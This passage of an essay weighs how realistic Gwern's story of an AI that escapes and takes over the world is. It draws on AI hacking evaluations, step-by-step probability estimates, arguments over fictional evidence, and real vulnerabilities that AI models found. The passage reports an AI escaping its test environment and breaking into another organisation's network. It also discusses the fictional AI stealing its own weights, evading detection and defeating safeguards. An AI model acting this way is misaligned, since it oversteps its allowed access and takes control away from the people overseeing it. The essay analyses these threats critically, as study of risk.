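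Cannell also overstated the leap in the story. The overnight run produces the first Clippy, which the narrator places well below human experts, rather than a superintelligence. Only Clippy2 matches the best human minds, and by Gwern's count the botnet had by then supplied 100,000 times HQU's computation, or up to 4.3 × 10²⁹ operations, far above Cannell's estimate for human-level AI. His objection is stronger when applied to the first Clippy, which has to find flaws, launder money and joke with sales representatives after training on a budget that any large company could afford. That version of the objection leads to nostalgebraist's question about everyone else's models.

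The two men disagreed more about what follows human-level AI. The commenter expected it to lead within "weeks rather than years" to superintelligence, meaning AI significantly more competent than the best humans ever at all relevant intellectual tasks. He thought most of the improvement would come from better software. Cannell thought software had little room to improve, and pointed out that training a competitive model takes months. He did think human-level AI might soon run 100 or 1,000 times faster than a human. In his view, this would add no more total ability than using the same computing power to run many copies at ordinary speed.

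So someone can expect a very fast takeoff and still find the opening of Gwern's story implausible. The weeks the commenter describes start only once human-level AI exists, and by then people would presumably have spent years using, studying and worrying about slightly weaker systems, whereas in the story they get no such warning before HQU.

### How abruptly hacking skill has grown

The idea of overnight competence combines three claims: that an AI can leap ahead within one training run, that it can hack well without practice, and that it can complete a long series of steps without a fatal mistake. Any one of these might be true without the others. For example, a model could improve slowly over years and still be reliable over many steps, or it could become highly capable in one training run and still set off an alarm early in its attack.

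AISI measures progress by "time horizon", the length of task that a model can complete with a given reliability. A task's length is the time a human expert would need. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which should succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 it estimated that the horizon had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024, or growing nearly sixfold in a year. Results on software tasks from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, imply a similar doubling time of 4.2 months.

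At a steady 4.7-month doubling, a week adds about 3.5%, which is fast but not overnight. In practice, the gains come in jumps when companies release models, and those jumps got larger in the spring of 2026. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both went well beyond AISI's earlier trends, and AISI couldn't tell whether they were exceptions or the start of a faster trend.

Forecasters noticed the same thing in programming. In January 2026, METR's Ajeya Cotra predicted that the best model would reach a horizon of about 24 hours at 50% reliability by the end of the year. Within two months she wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), because METR's estimate had risen from about five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to about 12 for Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later. Cotra didn't take the implied doubling every two months literally. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran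 from 5.3 to 66 hours, and the lower end would be barely an improvement over Opus 4.5.

Measuring AI ability by how long tasks take people can also create jumps. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks. He found that tasks taking people two minutes and tasks taking them 30 are almost equally hard for AI. A slightly better model can therefore cross that range quickly, and going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains. If AISI's hacking tasks behave in the same way, some of the early growth required little improvement in the models. The later growth is harder to dismiss, because Fithian found a nearly straight relationship between task length and difficulty above 30 minutes, and because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 could complete almost all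 of AISI's tasks, the longest of which takes an expert 12 hours.

AISI also builds "cyber ranges", simulated company networks that a model must take over from start to finish. One of them, *The Last Ones*, requires 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 14 hours. According to *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a summary of AISI's findings from March 2026, the best model of 18 months earlier had completed fewer than two steps on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 9.8, or 15.6 when AISI let it work for longer. In April AISI reported that Mythos Preview had averaged 22 steps and become the first model to finish. The average number of steps completed rose fairly steadily, while the number of finished attacks stayed at zero and then rose sharply.

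| Test network | Model | Attacks finished | AISI reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none | December 2026 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | December 2026 |
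| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | December 2026 |

Much of this abruptness comes from counting only finished attacks. If the 32 steps of *The Last Ones* were equally hard and independent, a model that managed each one 96.3% of the time would finish three attacks in ten. Raising that to 98.4% would double the number it finished. Real steps aren't equal or independent, but a small gain in reliability can still turn a system that nearly always fails into one that usually succeeds. Someone who counts only completed break-ins could therefore see almost none for a long time and then suddenly see many.

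The closest evidence on jumps within a single model comes from the second version of Mythos Preview, a later checkpoint of the same system. It finished *The Last Ones* in six of ten attempts, compared with three of ten for the earlier version, and was the first model to complete *Cooling Tower*. AISI concluded that notable jumps can happen without a new release. However, two equally good versions would differ by three or more finishes about a quarter of the time. The *Cooling Tower* result is harder to put down to luck, but the earlier version was already known to be a strong hacker, so the improvement was much smaller than HQU's between bedtime and 3 a.m.

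The events of 2026 also bear on nostalgebraist's question, because models now exist that can take over a well-protected test network, yet they haven't taken over the world. Ability is evidently not enough. Someone or something also has to want the result, and developers put safeguards on the models the public can use. The existence of weaker models in HQU's world therefore doesn't refute the story. But weaker models do put people on their guard. In December Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), warning that AI progress had changed the risks for every organisation. MoogleBook's researchers ignore 50 terabytes leaving the building, so their world has apparently not had a year like 2026.

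### Hacking an unfamiliar network

The hacking in the story takes less raw talent than the complaint about hacking without practice implies. HQU has studied millions of programming examples, read security papers, entered programming competitions and worked on live websites. It first breaks in with a textbook SQL injection, then downloads tools that other people wrote. Clippy needs roughly apprentice-level skill for its first few hours. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers two years of testing from November 2023, found that models could complete apprentice-level hacking tasks half the time, up from about 10% in early 2024.

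Finding a way into a strange system without instructions is harder, and AISI designed Zero Energy to test it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a network with stronger security controls than *The Last Ones*. The designers planted no weak path in it, as they had in earlier ranges. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reported that AISI spent five months on the range, built it with the security firm SpecterOps and had the NCSC review the design. Both Astra models solved it the first time AISI tried them. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which AISI hadn't seen on its ranges before.

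GPT-6.2 Astra's median time was 15.4 hours, at a cost of $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The fastest run took five hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in model use. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said they had expected the range to hold for much longer. AISI also said the results supported OpenAI's view that both models had reached its "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

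So a model doesn't need to have practised on a particular network, or to follow a route that someone left for it. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results don't show what a member of the public could do. This matters less for the Clippy story, because an AI that copied its weights out of a company would leave behind any filters that run separately on the company's servers.

Clippy also sells stolen coins, passes identity checks and talks to sales staff, none of which a cyber range tests. It does all of this for the first time and with real money at stake. Skill at breaking into networks is weak evidence that those attempts would go smoothly.

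### Ten steps without a fatal mistake

Clippy's route to a billion machines has about ten steps. It breaks into the website, copies out its weights unnoticed, and gets control of a few more computers. It finds the flaw in the currency, cashes out, passes the identity checks and raises its spending limits. Finally it finds the flaw in the Linux kernel, releases the worm, and holds off the researchers who investigate. Suppose that each step works 90% of the time and that a single failure ends the plan. The chance that all ten work is

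0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

A plan can be more likely to fail than to succeed even if each of its steps is likely to work. For a ten-step plan to have an even chance of success, each step would need to work 93% of the time, and for a 90% chance, 99%. Time horizons measured at 80% success can therefore mislead, since an AI that completes each step 80% of the time has only an 11% chance of completing all ten.

Retries greatly improve Clippy's odds. If it can try each step twice, and the attempts are independent, each step works 99% of the time and the whole plan works 90% of the time. Parallel copies help in a similar way. If five copies each attempt the whole plan once, there is an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. But that figure assumes the copies fail independently, and identical copies will tend to make the same mistakes. If none of them can find the flaw in a piece of software, adding more copies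 won't help.

Retries also help only if failure is harmless. Suppose that half of the failures at each step, or 5% of all attempts, expose Clippy and end the takeover. Even with unlimited retries, its chance of getting through all ten steps is then 58%. Extra copies add to Clippy's risk if finding one leads investigators to the rest. The chance that five copies all get through without being caught is about 7%.

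In the story, the balance between these cases shifts as Clippy spreads. At first there is one copy on one server, and Gwern says any blow would be fatal. The break-in, the theft of the weights and the capture of the next few machines have to work more or less the first time. After that, most failures do Clippy little harm. If one cryptocurrency is secure, it can try another, and if one cloud account gets blocked, it has more. The worm is an exception, because Clippy can't take it back and researchers will start investigating once it is out.

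Most of AISI's published results come from forgiving tests. *The Last Ones* and *Cooling Tower* begin after the attacker has got into the network. AISI noted in July 2026 that its ranges lacked active defenders and defensive tools, and that it did not penalize models for setting off alerts. A model could make mistakes, try again and still get a full score. Even so, the newer version of Mythos Preview failed to finish *The Last Ones* in four of its ten attempts.

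The record on Zero Energy is much better, though 12 successes out of 12 are still compatible with a true success rate of about 78%. GPT-6 Astra's 11 out of 11 leaves out any runs that didn't finish. Breaking through strong security also tests a different skill from avoiding detection, and a real company's security staff would have 15 hours to notice a 15-hour attack.

Ordinary work is another reason for caution. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared benchmark-based estimates with figures OpenAI and Google had published on their internal use of AI. At 80% reliability, the benchmarks implied task lengths 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. Naam attributes the gap to the messiness of real work, and much of Clippy's plan is similarly messy. But his comparison covers research, not hacking, and tests can also understate what models can do. AISI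 says its own timed tasks do so because it limited how much text the models could process on each one. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR (2026) also warn, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

At least one AI has done something like the story's opening outside a test. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes a July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An AI found previously unknown vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. Booz Allen sells cyber defence and has an interest in emphasising the threat, but the events it describes would cover Clippy's first three steps, including those where a single mistake could have ended the plan.

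## The defence of the story as an illustration

Several readers thought Gwern wrote the Clippy story to help people picture a fast takeover, and that it can still do so even if it contains a mistake about cryptocurrency or game-playing programs. They thought the critics described so far were wrong to treat the story as a claim that has to hold at every step.

In the preface, Gwern introduces *It Looks Like You’re Trying To Take Over The World* with the words "It might help to imagine". Gwern gives no year or probability for the story's events. When the LessWrong commenter who works with zero-knowledge proofs hoped that nobody would "generalize from fictional evidence", Gwern replied, "Certainly not. Fiction is just entertaining lies, after all." Gwern wanted readers to learn from the research the story links to, and to think more flexibly about results that seem minor individually.

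Ruby, who curated *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* on LessWrong, wrote, "I like that this story is fiction." This is partly a joke, but he also hoped it would stay fiction, which implies that he thought it could come true. Another reader thought that concrete examples of business as usual ending in disaster were "worth a lot for helping build intuition".

David Manheim, who researches AI risk, gave the most ambitious defence, in an answer to a reader called Yitz. Yitz had suggested preventing the story's disaster by filling the internet with believable stories about friendly AIs, so that a system like HQU would recognise itself in one of those. "Reasoning from fictional evidence, I see," Manheim answered. He wrote that the point was that almost every reason people had given for expecting AI to stay safe fails, not that "this failure mode was likely". Yitz replied that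 the suggestion was only meant within the story's premises and wasn't a prediction about real life.

Manheim describes the plot fairly, since every safeguard in it fails, from MoogleBook's alarms to the plans for disconnecting the internet. But Gwern decides what happens to each safeguard, so the story can only show how it might fail, not how likely it is to fail. If five safeguards each had an even chance of failing, independently of the others, all five would fail about 3% of the time. A reader could therefore find every failure in the plot believable and still expect at least one safeguard to hold. The story is a better answer to someone who relies on a single safeguard and says that it can't fail.

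Another reader complained that the critical comments were mostly "nit-picking of examples" that left the central claims alone. This is true of some critics, such as the researcher who rejected the flaw in Clippy's currency but named other flaws that would have let an attacker create coins, so the plot still works. But nostalgebraist asked why slightly weaker systems hadn't already overrun HQU's world, and changing the story's examples wouldn't answer that question.

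### Illustration, possibility and forecast

People in these threads read the story in at least three ways, each with a higher standard than the one before. As an illustration, it succeeds if it helps readers see how familiar weaknesses might combine. As a claim about what is possible, it has to describe a route that an AI could really take. As a forecast, it has to describe something likely enough to plan for.

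*Some thoughts on examples*, a post in the newsletter Computer Things, describes "existential" examples, which prove that a category has at least one member but don't show how large the category is. For instance, the statement "all integers are positive" proves that false statements exist. Anyone can confirm that it's false by thinking of −1, but Clippy's route can't be checked this way because it hasn't happened. The story therefore supports a claim of possibility only as far as evidence from outside the story supports its steps.

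The steps also have to be possible together. HQU's run might produce Clippy easily, and there might be no similar AIs elsewhere, but each makes the other harder to believe. A well-researched story can therefore show at most that a path exists with no obviously impossible step. The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a real example of the kind of escape that opens the story, so readers no longer need the story to illustrate that part, but no real case covers the whole route.

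A path like that might have a probability of one in ten or one in a trillion. Someone focused on the stakes can give this difference little weight, as HQU does when a 0.001% chance of being Clippy is enough to sway it. A reader who worries about the Clippy story only because extinction would be so bad reasons in much the same way, and still needs to estimate the probability.

On Hacker News, one commenter treated the story as ordinary science fiction and recommended a less gloomy series. Another called this a misreading because the story made the "explicit, concrete claim" that "this scenario could happen". Anyone who disagreed, the second commenter wrote, should argue that takeoff would be harder or that AI would be easier to control.

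The word "explicit" is too strong, since the preface only invites readers to imagine a takeoff. But Gwern's replies to critics fit the view that the story illustrates a real possibility much better than the remark about entertaining lies does. Someone who only wanted to entertain wouldn't have needed to argue for the plot's realism, but Gwern insisted that cryptocurrency developers make mistakes as bad as the one in the story, and cited Russia's long effort to build an internet off switch.

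George3d6 worried that people were reading the story as a forecast and using it to reinforce their fears. Some comments fit this description. One LessWrong reader called the story "very influential" as an account of a possible path to doom, and useful for thinking about how advanced AI would arrive, but admitted there were clear criticisms of it.

A similar dispute followed *AI 2027*, a scenario that Kokotajlo later co-wrote and that, unlike the Clippy story, was offered as a forecast. According to the newsletter jasmi.news, Jessica Dai and Saffron Huang argued that the scenario obscured how much influence people have over the outcome and used its authors' credentials to make doom seem inevitable. The first criticism applies less to the Clippy story, because readers can easily see where people could have stopped Clippy, for instance by denying HQU live internet access. A list of such points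 is useful even if the plot is very unlikely.

### Fictional evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded LessWrong and has warned for many years that AI may kill everyone, named the objection that the commenter and Manheim both raised. LessWrong's *Generalization from fictional evidence* traces the phrase to a talk he gave in 2003. It defines the fallacy as drawing conclusions about the real world from statements that someone invented and selected for a work of fiction.

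Gwern's links fit only half of this definition. Gwern didn't invent the hacks and research papers behind them, but chose them to suit a plot in which the hacks have to succeed. Such a writer has good reason to link to thefts that worked and little reason to link to flaws that auditors caught or withdrawals that an exchange froze, though a forecaster would need both kinds of case.

In his 2007 essay *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence*, Yudkowsky argues that even the most careful story can't be a forecast, because a story has no way to express uncertainty. He illustrates this with a parody whose hero carries a titanium sword with 30% probability, an iron crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%, where a novelist would have to pick one. Gwern comes closer to the parody than most writers do, by listing several explanations for HQU's lucky improvement and choosing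 none of them, but after that the plot follows a single sequence of events.

Yudkowsky also objects to starting a discussion from a story. One bit of evidence halves the number of possibilities. He treats a scenario like that of the film *The Matrix* as needing 100 bits, 98 of them just to pick it out as worth considering, which is roughly like finding one possibility among 3 × 10²⁹. Someone who starts by asking whether the future will be like *The Matrix* has skipped nearly all of this work. The same is true of someone who asks whether the Clippy story could happen. Readers who consider that question focus on currencies and kernel bugs, and those who answer "no" may feel that the danger has been dealt with.

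Yudkowsky thinks people treat what they see in films as if it had happened somewhere, even though few of them believe it. When someone mentions a very smart AI, somebody else asks whether that didn't lead to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. He once caught himself doing this when someone pointed to a character in a Vernor Vinge novel who had advanced brain implants but didn't seem very powerful. Yudkowsky protested that the man had lost most of his hardware. Similarly, in the Clippy thread, PoignardAzur doubted that Clippy could keep its machines running after attacking humanity, and Gwern answered, "You forgot the triggered nuclear war". This is a fair correction about the plot, but the fictional war is not evidence of what a real AI could do.

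The commenter who works with zero-knowledge proofs saw a precedent in Yudkowsky's story *That Alien Message*, in which humanity plays the part of an AI that thinks far faster than its makers. The commenter believed that this story had done real damage by giving people wrong intuitions about the speed advantages of near-term AI, and feared that readers would also accept the Clippy story as a persuasive argument, whether or not they should.

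Yudkowsky thinks the worst effect of other people's fiction is that it stops readers from using their own imagination. Gwern hoped his story would do the opposite. *Bloomberg terminals for the rest of us*, a LessWrong post about forecasting, supports Gwern's side in general terms. It argues that forecasting is good for testing hypotheses but bad for producing them, and that compelling scenarios help people come up with new questions.

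The comments on the story offer some evidence for both views. One reader wanted to see the same takeoff begin the following week in a great power's cyberwarfare programme, with an AI that models itself on a "Russia maximizer" and still turns out friendly. Another wrote a long mock argument, apparently for future AIs to read, that they were more likely to become a benevolent AI from *My Little Pony* fan fiction. Both comments are inventive, but they keep Gwern's device of an AI that takes its identity from something it has read.

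### Why detail persuades

The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published the classic experiments on persuasive detail in 1983. They described a woman called Linda, who had studied philosophy and cared deeply about discrimination. They then asked which was more probable: that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85% chose the second. They can't have been right, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. For any two events,

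P(A and B) ≤ P(A).

Judging the combination to be more probable than one of its parts is the *conjunction fallacy*.

Professional forecasters made the same mistake. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations in 1983. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two superpowers would break off relations. The second group's estimates were about three times as high on average, although a break together with an invasion can't be more likely than a break with or without one. The invasion gave the forecasters a reason for the break, which made the break easier to believe.

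Gwern's plot supplies reasons like this all the way through. "A worm takes over a billion computers" sounds far-fetched. It sounds less so after one has read about the bug report, the log files and the flaw in Linux. But the detailed version must be the less probable of the two, because a worm could take over a billion computers in many other ways. For a whole chain of events,

P(A₁ and A₂ and … and Aₙ) = P(A₁) × P(A₂ given A₁) × … × P(Aₙ given all the earlier events).

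Adding a step to a story never makes the whole story more likely and nearly always makes it less likely, because each step multiplies the total probability by a number no greater than one. But the longer story seems more likely to a reader, because each new event explains the one before or prepares for the next.

This rule compares two claims on the same evidence, so it doesn't stop a reader from changing an estimate after learning something new. Suppose someone gives a billion-machine worm a 1% chance, then follows one of Gwern's links and finds that programmers have made the kind of mistakes such a worm would need. Raising the estimate to 3% could be reasonable. Gwern's exact route would have to stay below 3%, but it isn't a fallacy to find the general danger more likely after reading the story and its sources.

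Defenders can also point out that Clippy's route is one of many. If there were 50 independent routes to the same disaster, each with a 1% chance of success, at least one would succeed about 39% of the time. When a critic doubted that scattered computers could train a large model, Gwern similarly argued that Clippy could use any method that works and needed to succeed only once. But real routes are seldom independent. If no AI wants to take over, or none is capable enough, all 50 fail. A story that follows one route also doesn't show how many others there are.

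### The quarrel over the links

*Clippy²* estimated that the story takes less than half an hour to read, but that its annotated links would probably take weeks. One LessWrong reader felt "mild existential terror" at the number of links and was impressed that they showed every example to be feasible. A reader called Jiro replied that the links were a "Gish gallop", a term from debates with creationists for giving an opponent more weak arguments than anyone has time to answer.

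Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, called the charge "plausible", but asked whether any of the linked articles failed to back up the text. He thought giving references for a story's implicit arguments was better than leaving the references out. Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group concerned with AI takeover, was much less patient and found it absurd that Gwern, of all people, would need a plan to deceive anyone to write at length about scaling laws.

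Another reader more usefully distinguished the Clippy story from a Gish gallop, in which the arguments are independent and the speaker moves on to the next when an opponent refutes one. The story's links support successive steps of a single argument. The reader added that discussion would get worse if people couldn't make arguments with many supported steps.

I think that is the right distinction, but it has a cost for the defence.

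Refuting one of several independent arguments doesn't affect the others, but a single argument fails if any step it needs is wrong. So a defender who says that the links support a single argument can't also dismiss people who check them as nit-pickers.

Bensinger wrote that he would have welcomed criticism from a reader who opened the first three references, explained what was wrong with each, and concluded that the rest of the scenario was probably flawed too. If the story's realism rested on faulty details, he wrote, it would be "a dishonest magic trick", and plain technobabble would have been better. Finding three bad links would be strong evidence of a wider problem, because if only one link in ten were bad, three chosen at random would all be bad just once in 1,000 tries. Finding three good links would be weaker evidence that the rest were sound, because that would happen about half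 the time even if one link in five were bad.

LGS, who repeated the Gish gallop charge, did give an example, the phrase about learning "implicit tree search à la MuZero". The link first led to the MuZero paper. Gwern later changed it to a page collecting many papers, and LGS couldn't tell which was supposed to support the claim. The claim could still be true, as nostalgebraist argued, but a paper that leaves the question open is a weak citation. However, the plot only needs HQU to be able to plan, and doesn't depend on how MuZero does it. One doubtful link among so many is also poor evidence of a Gish gallop.

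Habryka and Bensinger discovered that they meant different things by "plausible". Bensinger used it for a probability of at least 10% or so, and had taken Habryka to mean more than 50%. Habryka put Jiro's hypothesis at about 1%. Other readers disagreed about whether "plausible" was stronger or weaker than "possible". People who call the Clippy story plausible may differ just as much, with some meaning only that it could happen and others coming close to predicting it.

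Gwern had expected first-time readers to react as Jiro did, and hoped that a second reading would change their minds. But it was hard to get anyone to read the story twice. Ben Pace, who also works on LessWrong, guessed that ten people would skim for each one who read both versions. Gwern considered printing the text twice, setting the versions side by side or adding a button, but thought that new readers would almost never turn on a feature. The reader mode therefore starts automatically, reveals a hidden link when the cursor passes over it, and switches off permanently at the end of the page. At least one later visitor reported using it as Gwern had intended.

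A reader who dismisses a detail as nonsense and then finds a source for it may start to trust everything else. That surprise works well in a story, but it may also mislead. The source shows only that something similar has happened somewhere, while the plot needs it to happen to a newly escaped AI on a particular day, straight after several other things have gone right.

### Which objections count

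The objections to the story are of different kinds. The flaw in Clippy's currency may be a wrong detail. The story also skips a step, because it doesn't explain how Clippy gets from hijacked computers to working factories. If some identity check existed that no AI could pass, a step would be impossible. The calculation for a ten-step plan is about the probability that all ten steps succeed. How much each objection matters depends on how one reads the story.

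| Objection | Illustration | Possibility claim | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong detail | Matters little if another detail would do | Matters only if nothing could replace it | Matters somewhat, as a reason to doubt details nobody has checked |
| A missing step | Matters if readers needed help picturing that step | Leaves the route unproven | Leaves the probability unknown |
| An impossible step | Matters if the lesson depends on it | Rules out this route | Rules out this route, but not others |
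| A low joint probability | Doesn't matter | Doesn't matter unless it is zero | Matters most |

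## Whether usable software flaws would be left for a newcomer

Clippy gets its billion machines through one flaw in the Linux kernel, and George3d6 found this step even less believable than the earlier ones. He wrote that "a large amount of the world's thinking power" already goes into finding bugs in the kernel and in common processors, so specialists would already have used up any serious flaw. He said new exploits are "very minor" and gave the example of Spectre, a processor flaw from 2018 that lets one program infer another's secrets, but only slowly and under special conditions. He accepted that such software still has flaws but thought they would give an attacker little power.

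One commenter had upvoted George3d6's essay but switched to a strong downvote on reaching this passage. The commenter told him that companies such as the broker Zerodium and the arms manufacturer Raytheon sell vulnerabilities to governments. Such firms had kept the major governments supplied for decades, the commenter said, while no comparable economic force was working on repairs. George3d6 asked how the commenter could believe this and still use banks. He repeated that attackers had already exploited the easy flaws, and added that new exploits are usually found in the same old, insecure products.

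The two agreed more about Spectre than the tone of their exchange suggests. Both thought people overrate hardware flaws, but the commenter objected to treating such flaws as typical.

Prices in this market partly support both of them. Zerodium advertised up to $2.5 million for a set of flaws that takes over an Android phone and survives a restart. A guest on the podcast Security Cryptography Whatever, who had given talks about the trade, warned that "up to" is an important qualifier because vulnerabilities differ so much. A buyer who pays anything like the full price wants the flaw to stay unpatched, as the commenter said. Powerful flaws existed in 2022, but finding them took rare skill, since nobody would pay millions for one that any competent newcomer could find in a weekend.

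The commenter and George3d6 were also partly answering different questions. The commenter claimed only that a slightly better AI could hijack a couple of servers, and offered to bet on building one that could steal a few keys to Amazon's cloud. George3d6 denied that a flaw could give access to a billion machines. Clippy needs a few servers on its first night and a billion machines by Sunday, so the plot could fail even if both were right. The commenter's claim is now hard to dispute, since an AI broke into another organisation's network in the Hugging Face incident. Taking over a billion machines is much harder, because the flaw must be in software that nearly all of them run, an attacker must be able to reach it from outside, and it must stay unfixed until the worm arrives.

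### The real flaw behind the story's flaw

Gwern's kernel bug closely resembles one in the news that week. *The Dirty Pipe Vulnerability* describes how Kellermann discovered that bug while working for a web-hosting company. In April 2021 a customer complained that some access logs wouldn't decompress. Kellermann repaired the damaged file by hand and forgot about it, but more complaints followed. He found 37 damaged files from the previous three months, 17 of them from three days, each the last day of a month. That pattern led him to one of his company's own programs, which was somehow changing files it only had permission to read. After ruling out everything else, he blamed the kernel.

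The kernel keeps copies of recently read files in memory for programs to share. It sometimes failed to reset a marker on a shared copy, which let a program alter a file it should only have been able to read. An ordinary user could exploit this to gain an administrator's powers. The mistake had been in the kernel since 2016 but was harmless until developers reorganised some related code in 2020.

Kellermann reported the bug on 20 February 2022. Kernel developers released corrected versions three days later, and he published his account on 7 March. The Clippy story appeared on LessWrong two days after that. Like his account, it includes log files that won't decompress and a bug that lets an intruder write to protected files.

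Brad Spengler, the president of Open Source Security, described the Linux bug Dirty Pipe as "about as severe as it gets for a local kernel vulnerability" in Packet Storm's *Linux Has Been Bitten By Its Most High Severity Bug In Years*. "Local" means that the attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. That may be why the security company Rapid7 rated the urgency of patching only as "when practical" in its notice about the bug, *CVE-2022-0847* (2022).

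In *It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World*, Clippy first looks for a flaw that it can exploit with as little as an HTTP GET, the ordinary request a browser sends to load a page. The narrator mentions Log4Shell as a model. Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a very common piece of logging software, and became public in December 2021. It let a stranger with no account take over a vulnerable server from anywhere on the internet. Clippy then settles for the log-file bug, which in real life did not give strangers this kind of access.

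Clippy creates a user account on each machine and "politely logs in", but Gwern doesn't explain how it first came to run anything there. Standard hacking tools and stolen passwords would get it into some machines. To reach a billion in 15 minutes, it would need a second flaw that worked remotely. Log4Shell shows that such flaws exist, so the gap doesn't make the plot impossible, but Dirty Pipe is evidence only for what Clippy does once it can already run code on a machine.

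Dirty Pipe also reached fewer machines than Gwern's version. It affected Linux kernels from 2020 onwards, and Kellermann confirmed that an older release of Debian, a popular version of Linux, was safe. Many household gadgets run kernels from before 2020. Most home computers with separate graphics chips, which are especially useful to Clippy, run Windows, so they have no Linux kernel to attack.

George3d6 wrote his essay months after Log4Shell and Dirty Pipe became public. He described new exploits as very minor, which was plainly wrong about Log4Shell and also wrong about Dirty Pipe on any machine an attacker had already entered. However, neither flaw would have let an attacker do everything that Clippy does with the flaw in the story.

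### What AI found in heavily examined code

Four years later, AI companies began to search the same kind of software systematically. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) described a month of such work at Anthropic in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*. They gave the model a program and its source code on a computer isolated from the internet and, in a one-paragraph prompt, essentially asked it to find a vulnerability. The model first ranked the program's files by how likely they were to contain interesting bugs. Separate copies then each studied a different file, and a final copy checked whether the reported bugs were real and important.

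The researchers reported previously unknown vulnerabilities in every major operating system and every major web browser. Many were ten or twenty years old. The oldest was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known mainly for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. Clippy, which spends $50 million an hour, would spend that much in about a second and a half.

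Another flaw, 16 years old, was in FFmpeg, a program that many services use to process video. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), the announcement of a programme that gave selected organisations early access to the model, added that automated testing tools had run the faulty line five million times without catching the flaw. But the researchers thought an attacker would struggle to do much with it, so its age is better evidence of the limits of earlier testing than of danger.

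The strongest counterexample to George3d6's argument is a flaw in FreeBSD, another free operating system. Mythos Preview found the 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD's file-sharing service and wrote a working exploit with no human help after the initial request. Anyone on the internet could have used the flaw to take complete control of a server that ran the service. Carlini and colleagues concluded that models can search even the files that people skip because "obviously someone would have checked that before", the same assumption George3d6 relied on.

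He was partly right about what remained. The researchers chose well-audited programs and wrote that almost all the trivial bugs in them were gone. This is a problem for Gwern's story, whose narrator credits the first Clippy only with "finding obvious bugs". Such a Clippy would have struggled with those programs, though not necessarily with a badly written web form or a new cryptocurrency.

The results on Linux matter most to the plot. Mythos Preview found a number of kernel flaws, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely. Even after several thousand scans, it couldn't turn any of those into a remote takeover, because the kernel has several layers of protection. But when it already had an ordinary user's access to a machine, it gained full control in nearly a dozen cases by combining two, three or four flaws. So in April 2026 one of the strongest AI hackers could go from user access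 to full control, as Clippy does in the story, but it failed to break in remotely, a step Gwern doesn't describe.

That failure is evidence about one model in one month, and models have improved since. The researchers also warned that some protections are weak against a machine that doesn't tire, because they work mainly by making an attack tedious.

In the same spring, a human researcher working with an AI tool found a flaw much like Dirty Pipe. Infosecurity Magazine's *Nine-Year-Old Zero-Day Flaw in Linux Kernel Discovered by AI-Equipped Security Researcher* reported that it had been in the kernel since 2017. Taeyang Lee, of the security company Theori, suspected that one way of sharing memory might hide bugs, and the tool then searched the kernel's whole cryptography section in about an hour. The flaw, which Theori named Copy Fail, worked reliably on several major versions of Linux and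 gave an ordinary user full control. It was already five years old when George3d6 wrote that there were no examples of powerful flaws in such software. Like Dirty Pipe, though, it was useful only to an attacker who could already run a program on the machine.

Mythos Preview also found weaknesses in the world's most popular cryptography libraries, the shared code that other programs use to encrypt data and check identities. According to Carlini and colleagues, the mistakes were in the code, not in the underlying cryptographic methods. Such mistakes can let an attacker read encrypted communications or forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Two of the three flaws the researchers singled out were unfixed when they published, so they withheld the details.

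Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a later progress report on the same programme, describes a flaw in wolfSSL, a cryptography library known for its security and used on billions of devices. The model built an exploit that would let an attacker set up a fake bank website that looked genuine to visitors. The library's developers had fixed the flaw by the time the report came out. The flaw affected about as many devices as Clippy needs, but the exploit didn't give an attacker control of them, so this flaw alone wouldn't have built a botnet.

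Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, rejected the common claim that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities, and complained that Anthropic had released too little detail to check its figures. Anthropic sells the model, so the complaint deserves attention. But if he is right that other models are just as good, more people can find these flaws than Anthropic implied, which doesn't support George3d6's claim that few flaws were left.

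### When everyone finds the same flaw

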